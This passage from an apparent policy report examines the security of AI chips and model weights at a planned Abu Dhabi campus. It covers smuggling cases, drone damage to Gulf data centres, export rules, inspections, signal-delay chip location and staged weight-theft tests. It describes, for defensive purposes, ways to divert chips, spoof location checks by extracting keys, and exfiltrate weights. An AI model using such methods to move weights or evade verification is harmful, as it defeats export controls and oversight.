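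The width of this range matters less to a campus than to a government trying to estimate China's computing power. An operator in Abu Dhabi does not need to know whether smugglers moved 50,000 or 500,000 chips last year, because either number means that there are experienced buyers and shippers for any chips a dishonest employee manages to steal.

### Are racks easy to count?

The cases give a good deal of support to David Sacks's argument that an official can prevent diversion by counting racks. They mostly involve resellers, shell companies, freight firms and rented warehouses. Prosecutors have not alleged in any case that someone removed installed racks from a large data centre run by an American cloud company.

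Some of the methods would also fail in such a building. The dummy servers sat in boxes, and nobody was expected to use them. Switching one on would have exposed it. An installed rack draws power, heats its cooling water and does work for customers who complain when it stops, so a thief who replaced one with a dummy would have to imitate much more than its appearance.

The Taiwanese case also suggests that it is useful to check whether a building has enough power for the servers ordered, because electrical capacity is harder to fake than leases like those in the Super Micro indictment. If each of the 130 servers held eight chips and each chip needed about 1.9 kilowatts, as in a GB300 rack, the order required roughly 2 MW. Someone with access to the electricity contract could have found out whether Chief Telecom had that much to spare.

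Sacks's critics reply that chips can disappear before they are installed in racks that can be counted. The cases strongly support them, since Hsu's chips, the Lui servers and most of Company-1's purchases never had to enter a working data centre.

A new campus is especially exposed to chip diversion while it is being fitted out, and again during each later phase of construction. In Abu Dhabi, workers were still installing equipment at least three months after the first chips reached the country, so some of the hardware was probably in crates for months, where it would have looked much like the stock in Company-1's warehouse.

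Spare parts pose the same problem on a smaller scale for as long as the campus operates. The 540 or so spare trays that the first 200 MW might need would contain over 2,000 GPUs. Even at the H100 price from the Lui case, these would be worth more than $70 million, which is more than prosecutors think Hsu got to China. Testing one tray would reveal the fraud if every tray in the storeroom were a dummy, but if only five of the 540 were, an inspector would have to test about 240 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

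Retired machines may be worth stealing too. This part of the critics' argument is an inference, since none of these cases seems to involve chips that a large campus had taken out of service. But it is a reasonable inference, because smugglers also deal in older chips. The pallets that agents seized in New Jersey in 2025 included servers built around the A100, which Nvidia had introduced five years earlier. An operator that replaces its GB300s in 2031 should therefore expect the old ones to have buyers and record where each one goes.

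Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that data centres built with smuggled chips are a dead end because nobody can service or update them. His argument is more convincing for a site with thousands of racks than for a small laboratory. The Next Web, reporting on the Taiwanese case, points out that a determined buyer could keep 74 servers running without official help. Thefts from a storeroom would supply buyers on that scale.

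Who runs the site also matters. An American cloud company has its own staff on the premises, detailed records of its machines and a lot of business to lose if the US government stops trusting it. These are advantages over a trading firm with a rented warehouse, but staff at a reputable company can still be dishonest. The people charged in Taiwan include managers at the local offices of Nvidia and Super Micro, and a project manager at Chief Telecom. If the charges are true, employees of the companies responsible for the checks helped the smugglers get past them.

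Some recipients in Abu Dhabi, including G42 and Core42, are not American companies. Nothing in these cases implicates either one, and both would lose an enormous amount if chips went missing. Still, evidence that large American operators have a clean record is a poor guide to how well another company controls its stock.

The clean record is also short because large campuses abroad are new. There has been little time for anyone to steal from one, for the owner to notice, and for a prosecutor to bring charges. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began in October 2023, but the indictment did not become public until March 2026, almost two and a half years later. If a similar scheme began in Abu Dhabi this year, it might not reach a courtroom before 2029.

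Sacks is probably right that it would be hard to remove many installed racks from a guarded hall without someone noticing. If he means that counting racks accounts for all the chips, his claim is much weaker. In both the Super Micro and the Taiwanese case, the alleged deception depended on people inside the supply chain vouching for their own deals, so someone other than the stock manager should keep the serial-number records, from the factory to the scrapyard.

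## War damage to data centres in the Gulf

Serial-number records are easiest to keep in an intact, guarded building. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. By late October, AWS had not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The outages affected banks and delivery firms rather than AI developers, but a strike could damage an AI campus in the same way.

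### What the strikes did

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf neighbours that host American forces. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notices that Amazon posted in the first days. Drones hit two Amazon buildings in the UAE directly, and another landed close to Amazon's building in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. 404 Media reported that the fire department cut the power at one building and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it.

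AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that if one fails, the others can take over. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. The Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* points out that this design can survive losing one zone but not a coordinated attack on several.

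Amazon's repair estimates kept growing. On 2 March it expected work on the Bahrain site to take many hours, then at least a day. By the next morning it called the recovery "prolonged". In April the war disabled a second zone in Bahrain and took that whole cloud region offline. In late April Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it gave up on recovering any data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved by then.

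Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the fact that it was still offline after July does not confirm the claim.

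The Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs US military workloads there. Amazon declined to comment. In late March the Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. The location had not been public, but two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted.

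Iran has drawn up plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel resume their strikes, according to EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece’s largest solar projects*. In early November the two sides were still some way from an agreement, an Iranian official said in EnterpriseAM's *Adnoc Gas has a potential new buyer for incoming extra supply* (2026).

### The new plan for the campus

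Emirati officials began to rethink the campus soon after the first strikes, according to six unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in September. Four of them said it will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Two expected the first phase to continue where it is, with some added protection against air attack.

Officials are considering building some of the later halls underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Three sources said the new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another source mentioned blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

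G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were under continuous review. This is consistent with the sources' accounts, since they also expect the first phase to go ahead. Reuters could not find out how close the officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and timing. EnterpriseAM reported in late October that the plan was still not final, although construction on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects had continued without broad stoppages.

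Some companies also rely on secrecy. EnterpriseAM's *UAE SMEs are borrowing again, but the conflict’s squeeze isn’t over* reports that Oracle intends to set up several more data centres over the next six months and will not disclose where. Secrecy might protect a small site, but it is unlikely to protect a gigawatt campus, because the substations and cooling plant are visible from above.

It is hard to judge how much the proposed defences would help, because there seems to be no public count of how many drones Iran aimed at data centres and how many the defenders shot down. Amazon's list of damage suggests that concrete alone would not be enough, since power failures and water also put machines out of action. Backup generators would not have helped while the fire department wanted the power off. Dividing a hall into compartments, each with its own power and fire-fighting system, might save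 more machines than thickening the roof.

Interceptors also need crews, radars and maintenance, which the host country's armed forces would presumably provide. A developer that sees the host government as a possible intruder would then have that government's soldiers stationed beside its data halls. Putting the launchers outside the campus fence would avoid much of this problem.

### Several sites or one

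Nobody has publicly documented a theft that dispersal or an air strike made possible, so the security drawbacks of the new plan have to be inferred. The clearest is the extra fencing. A square site of 26 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 20 kilometres, while ten square sites with the same total area have a combined perimeter of about 64 kilometres. Splitting a site into n equal sites of the same shape multiplies the total fence length by √n.

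Staffing grows faster because each site needs its own guards, however small it is. If each site has one Red Zone where two authorised people must always be present, that rule alone requires more than eight full-time employees at a single site and more than 80 across ten. Each site also has its own deliveries, spare trays and network links to protect. If ten sites each hold a copy of the weights and each has an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

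The benefit of dispersal depends on what the halls share. If two drones each disable one 100 MW hall, the operator loses 200 MW whether the halls are neighbours or 100 kilometres apart. If each substation supplies five halls, two drones that knock out two substations disable ten halls, or 1 GW. An operator can therefore get part of the benefit on a single campus by giving each hall its own power and cooling. Distance gives more protection against a large barrage or a failure of the local air defences. But it also forces the defenders to spread their interceptors over more places, and Amazon's zones in the UAE were already separate when Iran hit two of them.

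Dispersal also makes training harder because distance slows the exchange of data between chips, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* notes. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it crosses a 100-metre hall in half a microsecond but takes about 1,000 microseconds to cover the roughly 200 kilometres from Abu Dhabi to the mountains of Fujairah. An owner that follows the SL5 draft also could not connect the sites' Weight Enclaves directly, because each enclave has to stay in one facility.

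A better compromise is to disperse the computing but keep the most valuable weights at one or two strongly guarded sites. The other sites could run only public services, open models and government software. Putting the guarded sites underground would help against thieves as well as missiles, since a tunnel has few entrances and rock weakens radio emissions. The pumps, cooling towers and power lines would still be partly on the surface, so an attacker could stop the machines without reaching them.

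The parties may disagree about this compromise. A host government that wants its hospitals and ministries to keep running has good reason to want a copy of each model at several sites. The developer can rebuild a destroyed hall, given money and time, but can't recover stolen weights, so it will usually prefer fewer copies.

### Evacuation, repair and failover

Strikes weaken supervision just when people have to move data and equipment. Staff leave the building, firefighters enter without background checks, and repair crews come from whichever firm is available. Since a site manager cannot ask a fire crew to wait for a SenL-5 escort, it would be more realistic to let the crew in, record who entered, and treat every machine they could have reached as suspect until someone has inspected it.

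Failover, the switch to machines at another site, would also make a theft much harder to pick out from the traffic, because terabytes leave every building for legitimate reasons during the move. Within a day of the first Bahrain outage, Amazon sensibly advised customers across both regions to consider backing up their data and moving to other parts of the world.

By the end of April, customers who had not yet moved their workloads out of Bahrain could no longer do so or restore them from backups stored there, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company that uses AWS.

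Unlike bank records, model weights in a data centre abroad are normally copies of an original that the developer keeps at home. A hall that only runs finished models therefore has no need to rescue its weights, and the safest plan is to abandon them in encrypted form and revoke the keys. A training hall, however, could lose its latest checkpoint. A bandwidth cap tight enough to stop a thief would also keep the checkpoint from getting out in time, so managers might be tempted to lift the cap during an attack, the worst time to do so. If a courier takes an encrypted copy to a second approved site every day, a strike destroys at most a day of training progress and the cap can stay in place.

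Theft after a missile strike seems most likely to be opportunistic, because few thieves can choose when a missile lands. A spy already working at the site could exploit the confusion, and an attacking state could prepare one in advance, but both seem less likely. Opportunists threaten chips more than weights, because a salvage worker needs only to notice that a server tray still works and to know someone who will buy it.

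### A damaged hall, step by step

Amazon's notices do not cover what happened to its damaged drives and servers, so the following case is hypothetical. Suppose that a drone comes through the roof of one of the 100 MW halls in Abu Dhabi, which holds about 750 GB300 racks. Fire destroys a tenth of them, water soaks three-tenths, and the rest are undamaged but without power. With 18 compute trays to a rack and four GPUs and four drives to a tray, the operator has this to account for:

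| Condition | Racks | Compute trays | GPUs | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt | 75 | 1,350 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Wet | 225 | 4,050 | 16,200 | 16,200 |
| Undamaged, no power | 450 | 8,100 | 32,400 | 32,400 |

Losing power reduces the risk of theft from GPU memory, which soon loses its contents, but drives keep their data. Each drive can hold a complete 2-terabyte model, and one that no longer starts may still have readable memory chips inside. Amazon's inability to restore its customers' data offers little reassurance about theft, because Amazon had to recover whole working systems, while a thief might need only one readable drive.

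Encryption removes most of the risk of data theft from the damaged drives if the keys were never stored in the hall. If the keys were in the same racks, or nobody is sure where they were, the operator should destroy the drives before they leave the site. Shredding the 21,600 burnt and wet drives at one a minute would take 15 days of continuous work, with two people from different employers checking each serial number. The operator would also need a shredder with its own power supply ready before the strike.

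The accelerators are harder to deal with because many of the wet ones will work again once they are dry. At the H100 price from the Lui case, the 16,200 wet GPUs are worth about $570 million. A dishonest salvage firm that wrote off 5% of them as beyond repair and then sold them would have 810 GPUs worth $28 million, and the paperwork would look normal. An insurer that has paid for damaged goods often takes ownership of them and sells what it can, so the owner's policy should forbid anyone to resell accelerators without the exporter's consent.

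Fire may also have made serial numbers unreadable. Weighing the debris is too imprecise to replace them. The 1,350 burnt trays weighed 39 tonnes when intact, so even a 1% error would hide the loss of 13 trays, and burning changes the weight by far more than that. The operator can count the trays more reliably by recording each one's position in the rack beforehand and clearing the hall rack by rack on camera. Any tray it still can't find should be counted as missing and possibly diverted, rather than as destroyed.

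The other 450 racks are undamaged, but strangers may have been near them for hours while the cameras were down. Someone could fit a small device to a cable or circuit board in minutes, and attestation might not reveal it. Staff should open and inspect every tray in these racks before the operator loads valuable weights on them again. At 15 minutes per tray, 8,100 trays would take about 2,000 hours, or ten days for a team of 25 working eight-hour shifts. Everyone will be in a hurry to restart the racks, and a customer who is losing money every hour will press the operator to skip the inspection.

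OpenAI may still be able to write such duties into its contract. The Emiratis expected the company to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, but it had not signed a lease by September, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

### How far the lesson travels

The Gulf strikes show that a state at war may attack commercial data centres, that separate zones can fail together, and that repairs can take more than half a year. They don't give planners a rate of attack to use elsewhere, because Iran is just across the water from the UAE and had American bases there to target. A campus in Qatar would be in much the same position, but one in Brazil would not.

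The physical damage at an AI campus may also differ. Amazon's buildings served ordinary cloud customers, while an AI hall holds far more expensive equipment in one building. At $35,000 each, the 54,000 GPUs in the example cost about $1.9 billion. The hall is also full of coolant pipes that a blast could burst, so it might suffer more water damage even without a fire.

Interceptors make sense only where an enemy is within range. But fires, floods and earthquakes also bring salvage crews and other strangers into data halls, so even in the safest countries, operators need to decide in advance who may remove broken trays.

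## Licence conditions, inspections and security tests

A rule about who may remove a broken tray does little good unless someone checks that staff follow it. The American and Emirati governments have promised such checks for the campus in Abu Dhabi but have given few details of how they work.

### What the governments and G42 have promised

The U.S. and UAE governments agreed to improve know-your-customer checks together when their presidents attended the unveiling in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Two weeks later, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, also said that the involvement of leading American companies would fully protect the chips from diversion and unauthorised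 access.

Al Otaiba was describing a scheme that G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says that the scheme grew out of an assurance agreement between the governments and that American officials and Microsoft heavily influenced its design. G42 says the scheme consists of physical and logical access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated systems from others. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a US State Department statement that the scheme was already operating by March 2026.

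G42 wants to add what it calls a common operating picture, a continuous view of where the American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. The system would check the chips' location and use cryptography to track computing down to individual tokens. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said this could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. It should not be counted as a working safeguard yet, because G42 announced only an intention, and the State Department said in spring 2026 that the company and its partners were still exploring the idea.

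Neither Al Otaiba's statement nor G42's announcement names an auditor, gives a schedule or explains what would happen if the company failed an audit. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how strict the audit scheme is.

### Licences and their conditions

The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals for G42 and the Saudi company Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not list these requirements, but it says the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, was discussing them with the companies. Some terms may therefore still have been open. In a release carried by Medianet (2025), G42 described its scheme as approved under the department's guidelines.

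The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for the requirements to be published as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. This seems reasonable, because BIS published its policy for judging certain chip sales to China that same month (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026), and those sales are at least as sensitive.

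Licence conditions have mattered less since the July 2026 rule, because approved recipients no longer need a licence. According to the Federal Register, the eight approved American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The approved government agencies include the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

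The rule sets no security standard, inspection schedule or limit on the number of chips for Microsoft, G42 or any other approved recipient, though it keeps the general bans on certain users and uses. In the entries for G42 and Core42, the address is marked only "reserved". The rule also doesn't make clear whether the November 2025 conditions still bind G42 when it buys chips without a licence. Al Kaissi said in July that the company would keep every safeguard it had designed, but it can revise that promise more easily than a legal condition.

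The US government's clearest published leverage over G42 is that the status held by G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it after that date, the two companies must become American or obtain a new approval. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen a clause like this. They could not say whether incorporating in a US state would satisfy it or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

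A change of ownership would not by itself make a data hall harder to rob. The licence renewal would be a good time for the US government to ask for inspection and test results, and to publish at least a summary of them.

### Why renting escaped the controls

American export law has mostly controlled the movement of goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia receives none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to BIS rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

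In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The wording did not expressly cover renting chips. Data centres in South-East Asia began to serve Chinese customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 wording always covered such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved.

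The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give such customers more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. TechCrunch estimated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, a figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

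On a large campus, 750 chips are easy to overlook. At 72 to a rack, they fill fewer than 11 racks, and they make up 1.4% of the 54,000 GPUs that one of the 100 MW halls in Abu Dhabi could hold. The GB300 is faster than the H100, so fewer GB300s would reach the limit.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts renting that much computing power to a restricted customer, its owner or operator must get a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops do.

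BIS adds together the power that restricted customers use across data centres that share computing resources or workloads. A buyer could still rent 7,000 chips by taking 700 from each of ten unrelated operators. The rule covers indirect access through intermediaries, but each operator would see only its own part.

### How operators check their customers

A supplier now has to ask a foreign data centre whether any of its customers belong to the restricted group. If the operator refuses to answer or does not know, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Being aware of a high probability that a customer belongs to the group counts as knowing it, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

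An operator therefore has to find out who owns a customer, where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether the customer is training or supplying models for someone else. Company registers and payment records help establish ownership. The operator should also check whether the order makes sense for the customer's business. A property firm like the one in the Tampa smuggling case might have an American owner and valid documents, but it would struggle to explain why it needed hundreds of GPUs.

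These checks work better on new customers than on established ones who resell. A software company in Dubai might have a hundred honest clients and one that is buying for a laboratory in Shenzhen. The campus operator has no contract with that client and may never learn its name. The operator can require resellers to keep the same records and open them to an auditor, though some will switch to another provider.

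The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports everything in the rule. BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower export status, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That threat may influence Abu Dhabi more than a fine on one company would.

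BIS used the same rule to abolish its specific export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists this among several repeals, including that of a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance in return for what CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* calls rigorous compliance measures. Under one of the scheme's published terms, operators approved to build around the world had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The published export rules now deal mainly with chips and their users, so a developer that sends weights to Abu Dhabi has to secure them mainly through its own contracts and engineering.

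### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to show where their chips are, was not yet law in early December 2026 but may be soon. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final package. Both houses still have to pass that package, but they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

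The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections are optional and need only be "periodic". An operator that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The criticism is fair, although the quoted wording would not stop the department from choosing surprise visits.

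The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill. He says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could of course track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution, but he describes a specific conversation that Nvidia could easily have denied.

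### Certificates

The cheapest assessment is a document review, in which an assessor compares a site's policies, diagrams and records with a standard and certifies that they match. This can show that the site has considered each threat and made someone responsible for it, but not whether a guard on the night shift would stop a technician with a drive in his pocket.

G42 says its controls are aligned with American standards, including the principles of SP 800-53, which is a weaker claim than being certified. SP 800-53 leaves many blanks for each organisation to fill in, so two sites could both follow its principles while one checked for data leaks every week and the other every two years. Anyone shown a certificate should ask which buildings it covers, who filled in the blanks, when the assessor last visited and who paid for the assessment.

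Standards written for AI sites would make certificates more informative. Assessors may be able to build on existing work, since NIST's July workshop included a talk on applying a British government cybersecurity assessment framework to a leading AI supercomputer.

### Inspections and serial numbers

In an end-use check, an official visits to confirm that exported goods are at the licensed location and that the user is doing what it promised. The Commerce Department's export control officer in the UAE is the obvious person to organise such visits. The July rule mentions that officer's work but doesn't give the number of visits or any results for G42 or other companies.

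Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that governments could start inspecting data centres immediately. Inspectors would count the chips, then install cameras to confirm that none leave. Most of the paper's other methods still need years of research. The paper covers treaties between rivals such as the United States and China, which are harder to verify than agreements between partners, so methods that work for those treaties should also work in Abu Dhabi.

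An inspector needs to know where the chips are supposed to be. A licence normally states this, but approved recipients in the UAE no longer need one, and the published rule doesn't list addresses. So the inspector has to get serial numbers from the manufacturer and a list of sites from the operator.

Counting chips is harder across several sites, because an operator with too few trays could show inspectors the same ones twice, at one site on Monday and another on Wednesday. Two hundred compute trays hold 800 GPUs and weigh 5.8 tonnes, so one large lorry can move them overnight. Inspectors can prevent double counting by recording serial numbers instead of totals, and by fixing numbered seals to the racks they have checked. If the UAE disperses the campus, they should also visit several sites on the same day.

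A count only shows which chips were present that day, and inspectors can be deceived. Super Micro's auditors, for example, were allegedly shown dummy servers. Inspectors should choose the racks themselves, ask staff to run a short calculation on each, and read the serial number from the chip as well as from the sticker. Surprise visits help most with chips that someone has lent out and could bring back in time for a scheduled inspection. If a tray was shipped to China a year ago, a scheduled visit would also find it missing.

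### Locating a chip by signal delay

Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = 200 km/ms × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, and the chip is within 500 kilometres.

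A circle of that size around a server in Abu Dhabi includes Qatar, Bahrain and part of southern Iran. China's western border is roughly 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in China, but poor evidence that it is on the campus. A server on the campus could locate the chip much more precisely, because a reply within 0.1 milliseconds puts it within 10 kilometres.

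Most errors make the chip seem farther away than it is. Cables take detours, routers delay data and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip. The chip can also seem closer than it is if part of the route uses radio, which travels at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that speed, so 5 milliseconds would give a radius of 750 kilometres.

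A smuggler who forwards the messages to a chip in China adds a delay that exposes him. He can avoid this delay if he extracts the chip's secret key and puts a cheap computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. They think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering, and published attacks have already stolen attestation keys from server processors. Scher and Thiergart suggest building the feature into new chips or adding a second processor beside existing ones.

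A missing response to a remote check is also ambiguous, because a chip can't respond if it is sitting unpowered in a spare tray, has failed or has lost its network connection. An air strike could stop tens of thousands of chips from responding at once. Someone would then have to inspect the site in person, so remote checks can reduce the number of inspections but not replace them.

Location checks have the advantage of running every day and revealing little about a site. A host government might accept a signal that places a chip in the Abu Dhabi area more readily than inspections by foreign officials. But the signal does not identify the chip's user, so it would not reveal that a restricted customer in Shenzhen was using the chip remotely.

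### Records of what the chips did

To find a customer running a forbidden job, an auditor has to account for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records what every chip did and then shows that too few hours are left for a forbidden job. The auditor tests the records by rerunning some of the listed jobs and comparing the results. This requires a data centre that both sides trust with sensitive data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

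The records would have to account for nearly every GPU-hour. A hall with 54,000 GPUs has about 473 million GPU-hours a year. If the operator cannot explain 1% of them, the missing 4.7 million hours equal 540 GPUs working all year. The GB300 is so much faster than the H100 that 540 GB300s would exceed the limit in the November rule. Since hardware on large sites fails daily, an operator could easily attribute 1% of GPU-hours to repairs. An auditor should compare those claims with the repair tickets and the parts used.

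An idle rack draws much less power than a busy one, so power readings may reveal work that the operator did not record. Scher and Thiergart doubt, however, that the readings can reliably identify the kind of work if a state is trying to disguise it. G42's planned tracking of tokens would be more precise, but even a perfect log would not establish whether an account belonged to a front company or who was behind it.

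An operator can also limit what a renter can do with the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping perhaps 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. The group could run a model that answers questions in text, but it would be of little use in a training run spread over many groups. This requires only minor changes to existing technology, and an inspector can check the cables without reading anyone's code. An operator could restrict a customer to such groups until it had confirmed who owned the customer.

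### Trying to break in

In a penetration test, the owner hires a team to try to get through the network, past the guards or into the power and cooling controls, and to report how far it got. Finding one route into a Weight Enclave proves that it can be breached, but finding none is weaker evidence that it is secure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hall has a serious flaw, and that the team would find such a flaw 40% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to 37.5%. Three clean results from independent teams would bring it down to about 18%.

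The owner can also distort the result through the rules of the test. Companies often forbid testers to bribe staff, threaten anyone, approach suppliers or touch equipment that is serving customers. These limits are sensible, and some are legally necessary, but they exclude much of what a state would do. A report that a team failed to break in should therefore include how long the team had, what it was not allowed to try and whether the guards knew about the test. A team of five with three weeks might at best stand in for one of RAND's criminal syndicates, but it is a poor substitute for a state operation with a thousand people and several years.

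The owner can test the defences against weight theft by staging a theft. Engineers create a file with the size and format of a real model but random contents, store it where the weights would be, and ask testers to get it out. The testers might send it over the network, carry it out on a drive, hide it in a model's answers or persuade a technician to take it. This tests guards, software, data-transfer caps and staff habits together, as a real theft would.

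A site that catches all ten test attempts could still be missing a quarter of real thefts, because a site that misses 26% would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). To support a claim that it misses no more than 5%, it would have to catch about 60 in a row. Tests for slow leaks also need to run for a long time. If the chance of detection is 1% a day, a 30-day leak goes unnoticed 74% of the time, so a single month-long test would probably end without an alarm. Repeated tests, however, could give the owner an estimate of the daily chance of detection, which is the least certain number in calculations of how long a theft can last.

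Security tests can miss weaknesses because testers tend to try the routes they know and staff behave better when they expect a test. Very few people should know the date in advance, and one of them should be able to stop guards from hurting a tester. Tests can also cover chip theft. For example, a tester with a forged work order could try to leave with a non-working compute tray.

Testing for sabotage requires other methods. A developer can compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the weights and compare it with the hash of the original at home. Any change to the file changes the hash, although a saboteur who controlled the server could report the expected value. To test power and cooling, the operator can disconnect a feed or pump and see whether the hall keeps running.

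Neither G42's announcement nor Al Otaiba's statement mentions penetration tests or dummy weights. The promised audits and third-party validations may include them. If so, a short public summary of the number of attempts, the methods used and the share detected would be better evidence of how secure the campus is than another description of its controls.

### Who does the checking

Most of what the public knows about security in Abu Dhabi comes from people who want the project to succeed. Al Kaissi calls G42's scheme the "gold standard" and says the State Department has used the same phrase. Both G42 and the department have reasons to reassure the public, since the company needs chips and the department is defending an agreement its own government made.

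Outside auditors would help if they were free to report bad news. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before the standards are ready. G42, Microsoft and Oracle are not among the six, and it is unclear whether the audits will cover data halls abroad. A company that pays its auditor can also replace one it finds too strict. For a campus, it would be better if the exporting government approved the auditor and received the full report at the same time as the client.

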